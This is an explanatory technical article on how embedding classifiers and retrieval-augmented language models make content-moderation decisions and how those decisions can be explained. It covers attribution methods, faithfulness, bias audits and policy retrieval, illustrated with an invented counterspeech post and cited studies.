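# Explaining automated content moderation decisions: embedding classifiers and retrieval-augmented language models

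## How the two kinds of automated moderator reach a decision

In content moderation, an online platform decides which user posts to remove and which rule justifies each removal. These rules, with their definitions and exceptions, make up the platform's written moderation policy. Large platforms receive too many posts for people to read them all, so software makes many of these decisions, and the affected users often get no clear explanation.

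An embedding classifier turns a post into a list of numbers and computes a violation score from that list. It learns from labelled examples which posts are prohibited, and never receives the policy text. A retrieval-augmented moderator looks up policy passages or earlier decisions that resemble the post and passes them to a language model, which returns the verdict. Mazzoni and Failla (2026) point out in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* that when a platform changes its policy, the owner of a fixed classifier may have to collect new labelled data or retrain, while the owner of a language model can edit the prompt.

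An engineer can explain a classifier's decision by estimating how much each word changed the score. With a retrieval system, the engineer can show the rule or past case that was in the language model's prompt.

This section follows one invented post through both systems: "Anyone who calls immigrants vermin should be ashamed." In this example, the platform's policy prohibits comparing people to vermin because of their immigration status, except when a post repeats such language to condemn it. The policy therefore permits this post, but both systems remove it.

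This is a typical mistake. Philosophers and linguists distinguish using an expression from mentioning it, and the writer of this post mentions the insult without using it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) links this confusion to the removal of counterspeech, meaning posts that answer hate speech. It cites an earlier error analysis of toxic-comment classifiers in which mentions formed their own class of false alarms, such as a comment whose writer says they deleted someone else's insult. Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves, raise a related problem that the written policy can contribute to. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) gives the example of ShieldGemma, a moderation model built on Gemma 2. ShieldGemma's hate speech policy prohibits racial slurs but permits positive references to a protected group, so a reclaimed slur can fall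 under both clauses.

### The embedding classifier

The first component is an encoder, a neural network that turns a text into an embedding. It splits the post into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("vermin" may become "ver" and "min"). As Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, set out, the first layer maps each token to a list of numbers, and the following layers transform those lists. During these steps the tokens affect one another, so the numbers for "vermin" come to depend on "calls" and "ashamed" too. A last step, called pooling, reduces the many lists to one, usually by averaging them position by position or by taking the largest value at each position. With averaging over n tokens whose final lists are h₁ to hₙ, the embedding is

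e = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n.

This vector has the same length for a short post and a long one. No position in it belongs to any particular word.

The second component is a simple model, usually linear. It multiplies each of the d numbers in the embedding by a weight and adds a constant:

s = a₀ + a₁e₁ + a₂e₂ + … + a_d e_d, or in short s = a₀ + a·e.

In logistic regression, the score s is the log-odds of a violation, s = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the estimated probability that the post breaks the rules. Solving for p gives p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)). Training finds weights that give high probabilities to posts labelled as violations and low probabilities to the rest.

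Suppose that for the invented post a₀ is −1.5 and a·e is 2.7. Then s is 1.2 and p is about 0.77. A platform that removes everything above a threshold of 0.5 would take the post down. A platform that removes automatically only above 0.95 needs a score of at least 2.94, so it would leave the post up or send it to a person. An explanation that covers only the score therefore omits part of the cause of the removal, the threshold. The score may be positive because most training posts with "immigrants" close to "vermin" were attacks and this post's embedding lies near theirs, but that is an untested guess.

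*LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes an embedding classifier that the Singapore government runs on its own services, for text that mixes English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. The team left a commercial OpenAI encoder unchanged and trained only a small network on its 3,072-number embeddings. The network has 0.85 million parameters, fits in 3.2 megabytes, and takes less than two minutes to retrain. It has one output for safe or unsafe, which the team evaluated at a threshold of 0.5, and further outputs for six categories of harm.

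LionGuard 2's safe/unsafe output and its category outputs disagree on about 4% of examples, so the system can mark a text unsafe without a category to cite as the reason. The team can inspect every weight in its own small network, but the encoder, which does most of the processing of the text, belongs to another company. The classifier also learned its standard from labelled examples rather than directly from any written rule. Three language models labelled the 26,207 training texts, and the team chose those three because their labels agreed best with those of six people.

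### The retrieval-augmented moderator

Here the work begins before any post arrives. The operator cuts the policy, or a library of past decisions, into short entries, runs each entry through an encoder, and stores the resulting embeddings. When a post comes in, the same encoder embeds it, and the system compares the post's embedding x with each stored embedding y. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

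cos(x, y) = (x·y) / (|x| |y|),

which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they stand at right angles. The system fetches the entries with the highest values. These entries are the retrieved context.

The retrieved entries can be rules or past cases, which affects what a user could later learn from them. Mazzoni and Failla test the two separately. To retrieve cases, they embed each message and fetch the five nearest earlier messages and the decisions on them, leaving the message under review out of the library. For Reddit posts, the earlier posts must come from the same community, since communities have their own rules.

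The system then assembles a prompt. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes its basic form as an instruction followed by the policy and the content. From this, the language model produces a probability for each possible label. The paper's example prompt also includes the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts, and it asks the model to think step by step before returning true or false for each policy. The reasons a language model writes for its verdict are called its rationale. A removal notice that cites only the policy would omit the account details, even though they could have affected the verdict. According to *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025), including the policy in the prompt changes the question from whether a post is hate speech to whether it violates the hate speech policy.

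The entry nearest to the invented post is the rule against comparing people to vermin, which shares its topic and a striking word. The exception for condemnation is in a different entry, whose wording is more general ("users may repeat hateful language in order to criticise it"), and it does not make the shortlist. The language model therefore receives the prohibition without the exception and returns "violation", with the rationale that the post compares immigrants to vermin. The cited rule is real and the post does contain the word, but the rationale is wrong because the writer was condemning the comparison.

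The second system also contains an encoder, which may have determined the outcome in this case by leaving out the exception. Opitz and colleagues treat it as a distinct problem to explain why a search ranked certain documents as the most similar and why a particular document is missing. A high similarity score can reflect shared meaning, a loosely related topic, or overlapping words. Standard methods for explaining a classifier cannot be applied directly, because a similarity score depends on how two texts interact, and the explanation has to cover pairs of words across them.

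### Explanation, faithfulness and plausibility

Here, an explanation is an account of why a system gave the output it gave. For an embedding classifier, the explanation is usually feature importance, a score for how much each word, phrase or embedding dimension changed the output. Methods that compute these scores are called attribution methods. For a retrieval-augmented moderator, the retrieved context or the rationale could serve as the explanation.

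Any of these explanations can be unfaithful, implausible or both. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. They illustrate the difference with an imaginary system that highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with these highlights, because the sensible-looking ones accompany correct answers, even though none of the highlights reflect how the model reached its answer.

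Asking readers whether an explanation seems right therefore measures only its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind when the stakes are legal, as when a judge relies on the reason given for a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the process it describes, so anyone who looks hard enough will always find an input for which it doesn't match the process. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is, for which model and on which kind of input.

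Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody can observe the model's decision process directly, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes. Researchers therefore use proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. One simple proxy is a counterfactual test, in which researchers change one thing, such as a word or a retrieved rule, and check whether the verdict changes as the explanation implies. For the invented post, they would add the missing exception to the prompt and run the language model again.

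Explaining one decision also differs from explaining a system. The writer of the removed post wants a local explanation, which covers that post. An auditor may want a global one, such as that the classifier removes most posts that repeat an insult to condemn it. A local explanation does not provide a global one. In a loan example from *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026), income alone may account for the decision on one applicant but be a poor guide to the model overall if other decisions depend on combinations of features.

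Whether local or global explanation is easier depends on the kind of explanation. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that the error of a local explanation is no larger than that of a global one, which suggests that local explanation is easier. But *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* reports a setting in which a simple step-by-step algorithm finds a global explanation within a constant factor of the best one, while no such guarantee is possible for the local version of the problem.

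### A study that compared the two designs

Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen (2025), in *Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats*, make a common comparison between the two kinds of explanation. They write that embedding methods are less accurate but "may provide more interpretable results" through feature importance. They also write that retrieval offers some transparency through the retrieved context, but "the reasoning process of the underlying LLM remains opaque".

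They studied toxic messages in the chat of Dota 2, an online team game. For the embedding classifiers, they used a small encoder that produces 384 numbers per message and trained two linear models on 80% of 159,571 labelled comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The better model was a support vector machine (SVM), which learns a linear boundary between the classes. They tested it on 654 Dota messages. To limit costs, they tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on only 100 messages, with no examples, with five fixed examples picked at random, and with the five labelled messages most similar to the one under review. The same small encoder retrieved the similar messages. They also fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compact encoder with a classification layer on top, on 2,613 Dota messages. Fine-tuning adjusts both the encoder and the final layer.

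| System | Test messages | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | US dollars per million messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM on embeddings | 654 | 0.808 | 0.938 | 0.612 | 0.50 |
| Fine-tuned DistilBERT | 654 | 0.943 | 0.954 | 0.918 | 5 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 100 | 0.910 | 0.829 | 0.906 | about 1,400 |
| GPT-4, random examples | 100 | 0.830 | 0.714 | 0.781 | about 1,400 |
| GPT-4, retrieved examples | 100 | 0.880 | 0.750 | 0.938 | about 1,650 |
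| GPT-3.5, no examples | 100 | 0.790 | 0.628 | 0.844 | 1,400 |
| GPT-3.5, retrieved examples | 100 | 0.670 | 0.492 | 0.969 | 1,650 |

Precision is the share of flagged messages that were toxic, and recall is the share of toxic messages that the system flagged. Since 32 of the 100 messages were toxic, these figures can be converted into counts. With retrieval, GPT-4 caught 30 toxic messages instead of 29, but flagged ten harmless ones instead of six. GPT-3.5's false alarms doubled from 16 to 32. Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen found no statistically significant gain from retrieval, though only a large effect would have been detectable in a sample this small.

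The gap between the SVM and GPT-4 is smaller than it looks. The SVM's main weakness is missing toxic messages, and its results imply that about 45% of its 654 test messages were toxic, compared with 32% in the language models' sample. At the same error rates, it would score about 0.85 on a sample that was 32% toxic. The SVM was also trained on Wikipedia comments, while the language models in the retrieval condition received labelled messages from the same Dota dataset as the test messages. Unlike Mazzoni and Failla, Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen describe no step that kept a test message out of its own retrieval library. The DistilBERT result suggests that training data accounts for much of the difference, since an encoder with a classification layer beat GPT-4 when trained on Dota chat. This weakens the premise that a platform must give up accuracy to get feature importance.

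GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, but results with newer models are similar. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee, 2026) compared 26 embedding models with ten language models. On a set of toxic comments, the best embedding model reached 94.4% accuracy, against 89.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The embedding models again had the full labelled training set, while the language models had only instructions. Language models also still cost orders of magnitude more to run. On a general text-sorting task, *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) puts fine-tuned encoders at $7 to $11 per million requests and prompted language models at $463 to $2,702.

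In a moderation test with 1,500 examples, *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (2026) found that retrieved material raised the share of posts assigned to exactly the right category from 46.7% to 82.1%. Randomly chosen material raised it only to 57.0%. This matters for explanation because a removal notice would cite the category. Retrieval had little effect on whether the system recognized a post as risky at all. It caught 98.8% of risky posts instead of 95.7%, and wrongly flagged 7.1% of harmless ones instead of 6.4%. The benefit depends on the model. Mazzoni and Failla tested two systems that read text as a language model does but return a choice or a probability instead of prose. Past cases made Jev better at picking the violated rule. With Laya, they often changed how many posts it flagged without making it better at telling violations from permitted posts.

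In the Dota study, Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen give an opinion about explanation but do not test it. They computed no feature importance scores, and their SVM may not have had simple weights to report, because they describe a linear model in the body of the paper but list a non-linear kernel in the appendix. They capped the language models' answers at 16 tokens, which left room for a label but hardly any for a rationale. They come closest to an explanation when they comment on one error. The retrieval system flagged "The cancer lancer", a nickname for a character in the game, and they blame retrieved examples in which "cancer" appeared in toxic messages. This is plausible, but they did not check it by removing those examples and running the model again.

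## The case for embedding classifiers explained by feature importance

People who favour embedding classifiers often point out that the last step of the decision is ordinary arithmetic. If a platform discloses the weights, the threshold and a post's embedding, anyone can recompute the score in a spreadsheet. In their survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) count linear models among the most interpretable. The size of a weight shows how strongly an input affects the result, and its sign shows the direction.

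The output is also repeatable. A platform that keeps its encoder and weights can rescore a removed post during an appeal a year later and get the same result. In the Bank of England working paper *Improving text classification*, Buckmann and Hill (2025) contrast this with commercial language models, which a vendor can update or withdraw. The advantage is smaller when a vendor also supplies the encoder, as in the Singapore government's LionGuard 2.

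Supporters also argue that an engineer can measure how much each word mattered by changing the post and running the classifier again. This takes many runs, so speed matters. Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen report under 10 milliseconds per message for embedding classifiers on an ordinary processor, against 700 to 1,100 milliseconds for a call to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. There are 256 ways to keep or drop the eight words of "Anyone who calls immigrants vermin should be ashamed." At those speeds, an embedding classifier would score all 256 versions in under three seconds, while GPT-4 would take almost five minutes to score them one at a time.

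### Scores for embedding dimensions

When the final step is linear, an engineer can divide the score exactly among the numbers in the embedding. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give the formula for the contribution of dimension j:

φⱼ = aⱼ(eⱼ − ēⱼ),

where aⱼ and eⱼ are the weight and the post's value, as before, and ēⱼ is the average value over a reference set of posts. The formula assumes that the dimensions vary independently. Added to the score of the average embedding, the contributions give the post's score.

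This is correct but useless to the writer of the post, who might learn that dimension 1,732 contributed 0.4. As Mumuni and Mumuni note, people can interpret a linear model only if its inputs mean something to them. If the inputs are correlated, a weight also no longer shows what its own input contributes. Embeddings have both problems. Buckmann and Hill examined embeddings of 4,096 numbers and found the numbers so strongly correlated that ten combinations of them captured 58% to 79% of the variation, depending on the task.

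They also tried to shorten the formula by using lasso regression, which sets most weights to zero, to select a few dimensions, and then fitting an ordinary model to those alone. With larger training samples, models that used fewer than five of the 4,096 dimensions often matched or nearly matched the full model's accuracy. Such a formula fits on one line, and an auditor can check it by hand. But its inputs still have no names, and because the dimensions overlap so much, a different handful might well have worked equally well. To give users an explanation they can read, the engineer has to trace the decision back through the encoder to the words.

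### Scores for words

Suppose a different classifier from the one in the previous section gives the running post a log-odds score of 0.5. An engineer removes "vermin", "ashamed" or both, keeps the other six words, and runs the classifier on each version.

| Words present | Log-odds | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| "vermin" only | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| "ashamed" only | −2.5 | 0.08 |
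| Both (the actual post) | 0.5 | 0.62 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the platform removes the post.

The simplest attribution method is deletion, also known as occlusion. The score of word k is the drop in the output when the engineer takes the word out:

φₖ = s(post) − s(post without k).

For "vermin" this is 0.5 − (−2.5) = 3.0, and for "ashamed" it is 0.5 − 1.5 = −1.0. A post of n words needs only n + 1 runs. But the two scores sum to 2.0, while the two words together raised the log-odds by 2.5, from −2.0 to 0.5, because the effect of each word depends on whether the other is there. The scores can mislead badly when a post contains two insults and either would be enough for removal. Deleting one insult barely changes the output, so both can get scores near zero.

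Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME produces many altered copies of the post, each with a random selection of words missing, and records the classifier's output for each copy. It then fits a small linear model to those outputs. With zᵢ equal to 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is missing, LIME looks for the numbers b that minimize

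Σ π(z) [s(z) − (b₀ + b₁z₁ + … + bₙzₙ)]².

The sum runs over the altered copies. The factor π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, where D is the distance between a copy and the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. LIME also limits how many words may have a non-zero b, to keep the list short. Each non-zero b is the importance of its word.

Suppose the full text of the running post has weight 1, each copy missing one word has weight 0.5, and the copy missing both has weight 0.25. The best fit gives "vermin" a score of 3.17 and "ashamed" a score of −0.83. The small model scores the full post at 0.56 instead of the true 0.5 because no linear formula can match all four values. With longer posts, the random choice of copies also affects the scores, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in LIME's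 scores.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's earnings among its members. Imagine adding the words to the post one at a time, in every possible order, and noting how much the log-odds change when a given word arrives. The average of those changes is the word's Shapley value. In symbols, with F the set of n words and S any group of words that leaves out word i,

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ s(S with i) − s(S) ].

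Two words can be added in only two orders. Adding "vermin" first raises the log-odds from −2.0 to 1.5, a change of 3.5. Adding it after "ashamed" raises them from −2.5 to 0.5, a change of 3.0. Its Shapley value is the average of these changes, 3.25. Adding "ashamed" changes the log-odds by −0.5 if it comes first and −1.0 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is −0.75. The two values sum to 2.5, which is the total change from −2.0 with neither word to 0.5 with both.

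Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that give each word one number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values have three properties together. The scores must sum to the model's output (local accuracy), and a feature that is absent must get zero (missingness). And if a model changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before in every combination, the word's score must not fall (consistency). LIME with its usual weights can break the first and the last of these. Lundberg and Lee also showed how to repair it. If the regression has to match the full post and the empty post exactly, and each copy with k of n words left gets the weight

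(n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n, then LIME's regression returns the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee named this Kernel SHAP.

Computing exact Shapley values for a 30-word post would require scoring more than a billion combinations of words, so engineers estimate the values from a sample of combinations. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) repeated this calculation on the same text with the same model and found that the top-ranked features varied from run to run. They varied less when the researchers scored whole sentences instead of words. A platform that relies on its classifier giving repeatable results therefore also has to reuse the same random sample each time it explains a given post, or two moderators who open the same case may see different words highlighted.

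Integrated gradients work differently. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when one input number changes slightly. The gradient alone can be misleading. They give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x would get no credit for a rise that it caused entirely. Their solution is to add up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline x′ to the actual input x:

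IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂s(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα.

For text, x holds the vectors that the encoder's first layer assigns to the tokens, and a word's score is the sum of the scores for the numbers in its vectors. The baseline is a vector of zeros. It corresponds to no real text, but Sundararajan and colleagues argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small vectors. A computer approximates the integral with a sum of 20 to 300 steps. The scores must add up to s(x) − s(x′), so the engineer can check their total and use more steps if it is off.

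If the log-odds in the running example followed the formula −2 + 3.5v − 0.5a − 0.5va as "vermin" (v) and "ashamed" (a) went gradually from 0 to 1, integrated gradients would give 3.25 for "vermin" and −0.75 for "ashamed", the same as Shapley values. A real encoder is less regular, so the two methods can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. With a baseline of 0 and 0 and inputs of 1 and 3, integrated gradients give all the credit to the input of 1, while the Shapley approach splits it equally. They call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective. They also claimed that integrated gradients are the only method with certain properties. Others found counterexamples, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives sets of properties that only integrated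 gradients satisfy.

| Method | "vermin" | "ashamed" | Sum | What the engineer needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 3.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 | Scores for altered posts |
| LIME | 3.17 | −0.83 | 2.33 | Scores for altered posts |
| Shapley values | 3.25 | −0.75 | 2.50 | Scores for altered posts |
| Integrated gradients | 3.25 | −0.75 | 2.50 | Gradients, and so the weights of the encoder and classifier |

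The requirements in the last column limit who can produce each explanation. LionGuard 2's developers can use deletion, LIME or Shapley values because OpenAI's encoder returns an embedding for any text they send. They can't trace gradients back to the words because OpenAI hasn't released the encoder's weights. An outside auditor can use the same three methods if allowed to submit texts and see the scores. A user who sees only verdicts can, at most, find out which edits get the post approved.

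Each of these methods also needs a way to represent a missing word, and different choices give different scores. Buckmann and Hill delete the word, Zafar and colleagues replace it with a token for unknown words, and Lundberg and Lee average over what else might have stood there. The scores also depend on the scale. Computing Shapley values for the running post on probabilities instead of log-odds gives "vermin" 0.62 and "ashamed" −0.12, which makes "ashamed" look slightly less important relative to "vermin". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes a checklist for reporting such choices, including the exact output being explained, the baseline and the sampling error. A removal notice that reads only "the word 'vermin' contributed most" omits all of this, though in this example every method gives the same order.

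### What the writer of the post learns

The writer can see from the scores that one word led to the removal. Without "vermin", the estimated probability of a violation would have been 0.08, and the post would have stayed up. The writer can appeal by pointing out that the word describes what other people say, or can rephrase the post. A moderator who sees nearly all the weight on one word has a reason to read the sentence again.

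The writer cannot learn from the scores which rule the platform applied. A policy might prohibit dehumanizing comparisons in one clause, insults in another and harassment in a third, and a high score for "vermin" could fit all three. The classifier never received the clauses, so no attribution method can recover one from it. Category outputs like LionGuard 2's would narrow the possibilities, but they lack the definitions and exceptions the writer would need to contest the decision.

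The exception for condemnation raises a further difficulty because it depends on how words combine. In the example, "ashamed" lowers the log-odds by 0.5 when "vermin" is absent and by 1.0 when it is present. This difference is the only sign in the four scores that the classifier might treat disapproval of an insult as a special case, and it is lost when the Shapley value averages the two effects into −0.75. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for integrated gradients, which do not address interactions between inputs or the logic the network uses. An engineer who wants to know whether the classifier takes account of condemnation would do better to publish all four scores, or to test many pairs of posts that differ only in whether they endorse the insult.

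### The Bank of England study

Buckmann and Hill offer the most direct evidence that an embedding classifier can be accurate and still give sensible word scores. For their encoder, they used a compressed version of the language model Llama 2 7B that runs on an ordinary computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. They put each text inside a short prompt that states the task, such as a question about whether a tweet is ironic. They ignored the model's answer and used the 4,096 numbers from its last layer as the embedding.

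On these embeddings they trained a logistic regression with a ridge penalty. Training looks for the weights a that minimize

−Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)] + λ|a|²,

where y is 1 or 0 according to the label and p is the probability that the model estimates. The sum is large when the model gives high probabilities to wrong answers, and the last term discourages large weights. Some protection of this kind is necessary with so many dimensions and so few examples. With seven examples per class, Buckmann and Hill's formula implies that about two of the 4,096 dimensions would separate the classes perfectly by pure chance. A model that relied on those dimensions would have a simple formula and an arbitrary basis for its decisions.

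Tests of the method covered 17 tasks, from film reviews and spam to legal questions, including one set of tweets labelled for hate speech and another for offensive language. For comparison, GPT-4 did the same tasks without any examples.

| Task | 10 training examples | 100 | 400 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful tweets | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
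| Average of 17 tasks | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

The figures are accuracies. Given enough examples, the regression overtook GPT-4 on all but four of the tasks. To do so, it needed about 62 examples per class for hateful tweets and 125 for offensive ones. These two moderation tasks were among the hardest for both systems. The tweet sets were balanced, so random guessing would score 0.50. An accuracy of 0.72 still means more than one wrong decision in four. Without the prompt wording around the tweet, the regression needed 100 examples per class to pass GPT-4 on hateful tweets, and it never passed GPT-4 on offensive ones.

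For the explanations, Buckmann and Hill switched to a set of financial news sentences. They reduced the embeddings to ten combined directions, which lowered accuracy by one percentage point with large training samples, and computed importance by deletion. They then divided the scores within each sentence by their standard deviation to make the sentences comparable.

First they checked whether the scores depended on which examples the classifier was trained on. As a reference, they averaged the scores of 20 models, each trained on a different set of 200 sentences, and compared this average with the scores of models trained on smaller sets. Even with 30 training sentences, the scores of important words varied little from one model to the next, and the average shift from the reference was about a third of that variation. This is useful for a platform that retrains often, since users would not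 get a new explanation after every update. However, all the models shared one encoder, so the test doesn't show what happens when the platform replaces it.

Buckmann and Hill also compared the scores with human judgement. They independently marked the positive and negative words in 15 positive and 15 negative sentences. The rank correlation between the model's scores and the first author's marks was 0.31, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Words next to an important word sometimes picked up some of its score, and words near the end of a sentence got odd values. Buckmann and Hill suspect that deleting single words produces broken sentences, which affect the encoder's output unpredictably. So they used a grammar parser to delete whole phrases instead, and the correlation rose to 0.66. The phrase scores varied about 30% more between models than the word scores did.

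This supports giving users phrases rather than words, which fits Zafar and colleagues' results for whole sentences. But it is weak evidence for moderation, because it comes from only 30 sentences, marked by the people who designed the method. Buckmann and Hill also warn that phrase-level results are hard to label and interpret. A typical sentence reported that net sales fell by 5%, where "fell" is almost enough to determine the label. The running post is harder because its most striking word suggests the wrong label. Buckmann and Hill did not test explanations on the hateful or offensive tweets. Agreement with a person's marks is also evidence only that an explanation is plausible.

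### Using word scores to find bias

Word scores have worked better as a tool for developers. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. LIME showed that it relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The accuracy figure did not reveal the problem because the test messages had the same headers.

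In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) found a more harmful version of this in moderation. They trained BERT, an encoder with a linear layer on top, on posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech. To score a word, they masked it and measured the drop in the output, as in deletion. But they averaged the drop over many versions of the post in which a language model had rewritten the neighbouring words, so the score reflects the word itself more than its context. The 20 highest-scoring words included "jews", "muslim", "islam" and "mexican", as well as slurs.

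To see how this affected decisions, Kennedy and colleagues collected 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained one of 25 group names, and assumed that none of them was hate speech. The classifier was right about 77.8% of them, so it flagged more than a fifth. They then retrained it with an extra penalty, α Σ φ(w)², which grows with the importance scores φ of the group names. With a strong penalty, accuracy on the articles rose to 90.1%. On Gab posts, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 67.9 to 66.7, which is within the variation between training runs. Deleting the group names from all texts helped about as much on the articles but lowered the F1 score to 63.4. The importance scores were therefore precise enough to guide a correction that still let the classifier use the group names. Some of the flagged articles may have quoted hate speech, however, and the penalty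 does not help the classifier distinguish use from mention.

More recent work suggests that the problem persists. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) trained an encoder-based classifier on comments from news websites. It reached 94% accuracy, yet 118 of the 314 comments it flagged were harmless. In the false alarms they examined, Shapley values often put most of the weight on a single charged word, such as a swear word or a political term. Integrated gradients spread the weight over more of the sentence, which took in more context but made the explanation harder to read. Dhara and Sheth looked only at selected examples, so their study doesn't show how many of the 118 errors came from relying on a single word.

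Agreement between two attribution methods is not enough to confirm a finding. *Ben-Misandry* (2026) describes a classifier for hate speech against men in Bengali, for which Shapley values and LIME picked out the same top words. But GPT-4.1 had written the training texts, and the paper explains that the words might reflect GPT-4.1's habits more than the way people write. Agreement does not establish faithfulness either. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found that agreement between attribution methods did not track agreement with causal effects.

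Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, ran the largest test of word importance scores as a bias audit for hate speech detection. They measured bias in a decision by swapping the group named in a comment, for example "black" for "white", and recording how much the model's probability changed. They also computed an importance score for the group name in the original comment, using 16 variants of attribution methods. If the audit works, higher scores should accompany larger changes in probability. The best methods showed this pattern for race, gender and religion, and deletion was the best method on BERT.

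They also asked language models to judge whether predictions relied on bias. The predictions came from Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on 4,000 comments that mentioned race. Qwen3-4B flagged 86 of its own predictions as biased, but swapping the group mentioned in the comment changed those less than the rest. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, flagged 399. The swap changed those by 4.42 percentage points on average, against 2.35 for the others, so the larger model found some real cases but missed many. Importance scores separated the predictions far better. The swap changed the half with the highest scores by 5.02 points on average, against 0.09 for the other half.

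Word scores failed when used to choose the least biased of several models. Swapping the groups mentioned in a sample of comments and measuring the effect was more reliable and often took fewer resources. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) likewise reports that the size of attribution scores alone did not identify the hiring decisions that bias had altered, and its method changes the protected characteristics instead. Swapping is therefore the better test when an auditor already suspects a particular word. Attribution is most useful earlier, when nobody yet knows which words to suspect, as with the newsgroup headers.

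Wang and colleagues' results also weaken the claim that feature importance is a special advantage of embedding classifiers. Three of their five models were prompted language models, and the researchers computed word scores for those too, which was possible because the models were small and their weights public. The embedding classifier's advantage is then mostly that it needs less computing power and is easier to access. The advantage is larger over models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Wang and colleagues left these out because the scores mostly pointed to the model's own intermediate text instead of the comment's words.

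## The case for explaining a decision by the rule or example retrieved

Supporters of retrieval argue that word scores cannot show the writer of a removed post which rule the post broke. In a retrieval-augmented moderator, the rule or past case is in the prompt before the language model gives its verdict, so nobody has to reconstruct it afterwards. *Classification is a RAG problem* calls this an "ante-hoc" explanation, meaning one that exists before the verdict. Supporters add that a user or an appeals moderator can read and dispute the text because it is in ordinary language. The policy team can also correct the text without retraining a model.

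A reader learns different things from a retrieved rule than from a retrieved case. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, compare the two to civil law, which works from a written code, and common law, which works from earlier rulings. A retrieved rule states what the platform prohibits in general, but not why this post falls under it. When the system retrieves a case instead, the reader can see how the platform treated a similar post but has to work out which shared feature mattered. Mazzoni and Failla point out that legal theorists see the same difficulty with precedent, since a judge must decide which features make two cases relevantly similar.

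### Policy passages

The company Contextual AI built its Contextual Policy Engine to work from written rules. The engine has four components:

- The policy contains definitions, explanations, examples and borderline cases.
- The retrieval system finds the chunks of the policy that resemble the post and sorts them again to select the best.
- The generator is a language model that reads the post and the selected chunks. Contextual AI developed it from Meta's Llama 3.3 and tuned it to rely on the documents in its prompt instead of what it learned in training.
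- The orchestrator combines the instructions, the post and the chunks, and tells the generator what to return.

The tuning matters for explanation because any large language model has learned a general concept of hate speech from its training data. If the model classified posts by that concept, the retrieved passage would not explain its decisions. An engineer can check for this with a counterfactual test, changing the policy to see whether the decisions change.

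For the test sentence "Muslims belong in a zoo", the engine rated the content "Out of Policy", with dehumanization as the category and Muslims as the target. It explained that the sentence compares Muslims to animals, that the policy defines such comparisons as denying human dignity, and that the policy protects religious groups. This gives a user much more to dispute than a high score for the word "zoo". The user could argue that the sentence makes no comparison, or that the policy contains no such definition.

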